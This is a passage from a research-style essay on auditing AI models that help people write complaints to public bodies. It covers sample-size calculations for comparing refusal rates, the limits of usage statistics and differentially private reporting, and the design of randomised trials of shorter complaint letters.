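n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). With rates of 4% and 6%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0948 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,900 prompts per arm.

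| Difference, centred on a 5% refusal rate | Prompts per arm |
|---|---|
| 1 point (4.5% and 5.5%) | about 7,450 |
| 2 points (4% and 6%) | about 1,900 |
| 5 points (2.5% and 7.5%) | about 290 |

The formula assumes the two arms are independent, so it can overstate the sample size needed for paired prompts. If the model refuses both versions in 3.5% of pairs, only the busy version in 2.5% and only the quiet version in 0.5%, about 590 pairs are enough. But an auditor can't know these rates in advance, so planning for 1,900 pairs is safer.

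Testing several differences at once needs more prompts. With six independent comparisons at a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. Dividing the threshold by six corrects for this but raises the number of prompts needed to about 2,900 per arm, or roughly 34,000 conversations for each model. An outside group could still run an audit of that size because models can do most of the grading, though people should check a sample of the grades.

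The prompts also need to describe many different problems. Twenty versions of the same complaint about damp tend to get the same answer, so they provide much less information than twenty unrelated complaints. Jordan makes the same point about refusal tests, where precision depended on the number of different questions rather than on how many times each was repeated.

A model may treat two groups differently even when a test finds "no significant difference". If it refuses 5% of 1,900 prompts for each group, the true difference in refusal rates could still be up to about 1.4 percentage points either way, so the auditor should publish that range.

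Even a large audit uses scripted users, so it can't show whether real people send the letters. Testing only through a developer interface may also miss the effects of a consumer app's memory, filters and system prompt. Some of the audit's requests should come in the middle of a longer conversation, because earlier messages can affect whether a model complies. Jordan found that all nine models complied less often with a set of requests for critical opinions about institutions after first answering a harmless question.

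### What usage statistics can add

Only developers can see how many people ask for this kind of help. The estimate that about 1% of Gemini requests involve dealing with government comes from *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 15 million interactions with identifying details removed. Search Engine Journal reports that, outside work, government services and civic obligations took up about twenty times as large a share of Americans' AI conversations as of their active time.

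The published categories are too broad to reveal flooding. Google's *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy* divides government and civic use into licences, fines, fees and taxes (40.1%), civic obligations and participation (26%), government services (16.5%), social services (15.4%) and a small remainder. Someone renewing a driving licence and someone contesting a fine could both fall into the first category, but only the person contesting the fine adds an appeal to a queue.

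A developer could publish more useful figures, such as the weekly number of complaint drafts for each large channel, their typical length, and how often users decline a suggestion. It would have to do so without exposing anyone's illness or debts. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, describe a way to group conversations, extract keywords and summarise them under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published results would be almost the same if any one person's data were missing. Systems usually achieve this by adding random noise. An error of 20 hardly matters in a count of 10,000 drafts, but it could hide a surge from 5 to 25 at a small office such as a parish council.

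Drafts don't show what people actually file, but outsiders can study the filings that an office publishes. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) uses 687,241 complaints that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received between January 2022 and August 2024 to estimate how much of the text had AI help. Researchers could track the length of complaints in the same way, but few offices publish the text, and the text can't show who would have complained without AI help.

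### A trial of shorter letters

A randomised trial would be the best way to find out whether brevity helps. An ombudsman could put a drafting assistant on its website and randomly set it, for each willing claimant, to write either letters of the model's usual length or short letters containing every relevant fact. Everyone could ask for the other version. Researchers should compare people by the default they were given, even if they changed it, because a developer can choose the default but not what users do with it.

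The ombudsman would record whether each complaint succeeded, what remedy the claimant got, how long she waited, and how many minutes staff spent on her case. It should also count the people who started a draft but never sent it, because a default that discouraged people with strong claims as well as weak ones could otherwise seem to have simply saved staff time.

The trial would mainly test whether shorter letters make people less likely to win their cases. If 62% of complaints normally succeed, detecting a fall to 57% with 80% power takes about 1,500 decided cases in each group, and detecting a fall to 60% takes about 9,300. At roughly 800 decisions a month, the Housing Ombudsman would need almost two years to decide enough cases for the larger trial, even if every claimant took part. Savings in staff time would probably be detectable sooner. If handling times vary with a standard deviation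 of two hours (an invented figure), about 1,000 cases in each group would be enough to detect a saving of 15 minutes per case.

Waiting times are harder to study. If short letters free up staff, everyone in the queue benefits, including people who sent long ones, so the two groups may wait equally long even when the policy is working. A developer could instead randomise by office, for example by making short letters the default for complaints to 20 councils and keeping the usual version for 20 others. The councils would have to share their handling times and results. With only 40 councils, one that lost half its staff could distort the comparison, so the developer should match similar councils before assigning them.

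Ombudsmen could run the first kind of trial with an advice charity, but only a large developer could run the second, because a smaller developer's assistant would write too few of the letters a council receives. In both trials, caseworkers would see how long each letter was and might favour the short ones. The website trial would miss people who never visit an ombudsman's site. Its 1,500 cases per group would probably include too few claimants with limited English or a particular disability to show whether brevity harmed them. The researchers should recruit extra claimants from these groups, and stop the trial early if the short letters are causing them to lose cases.
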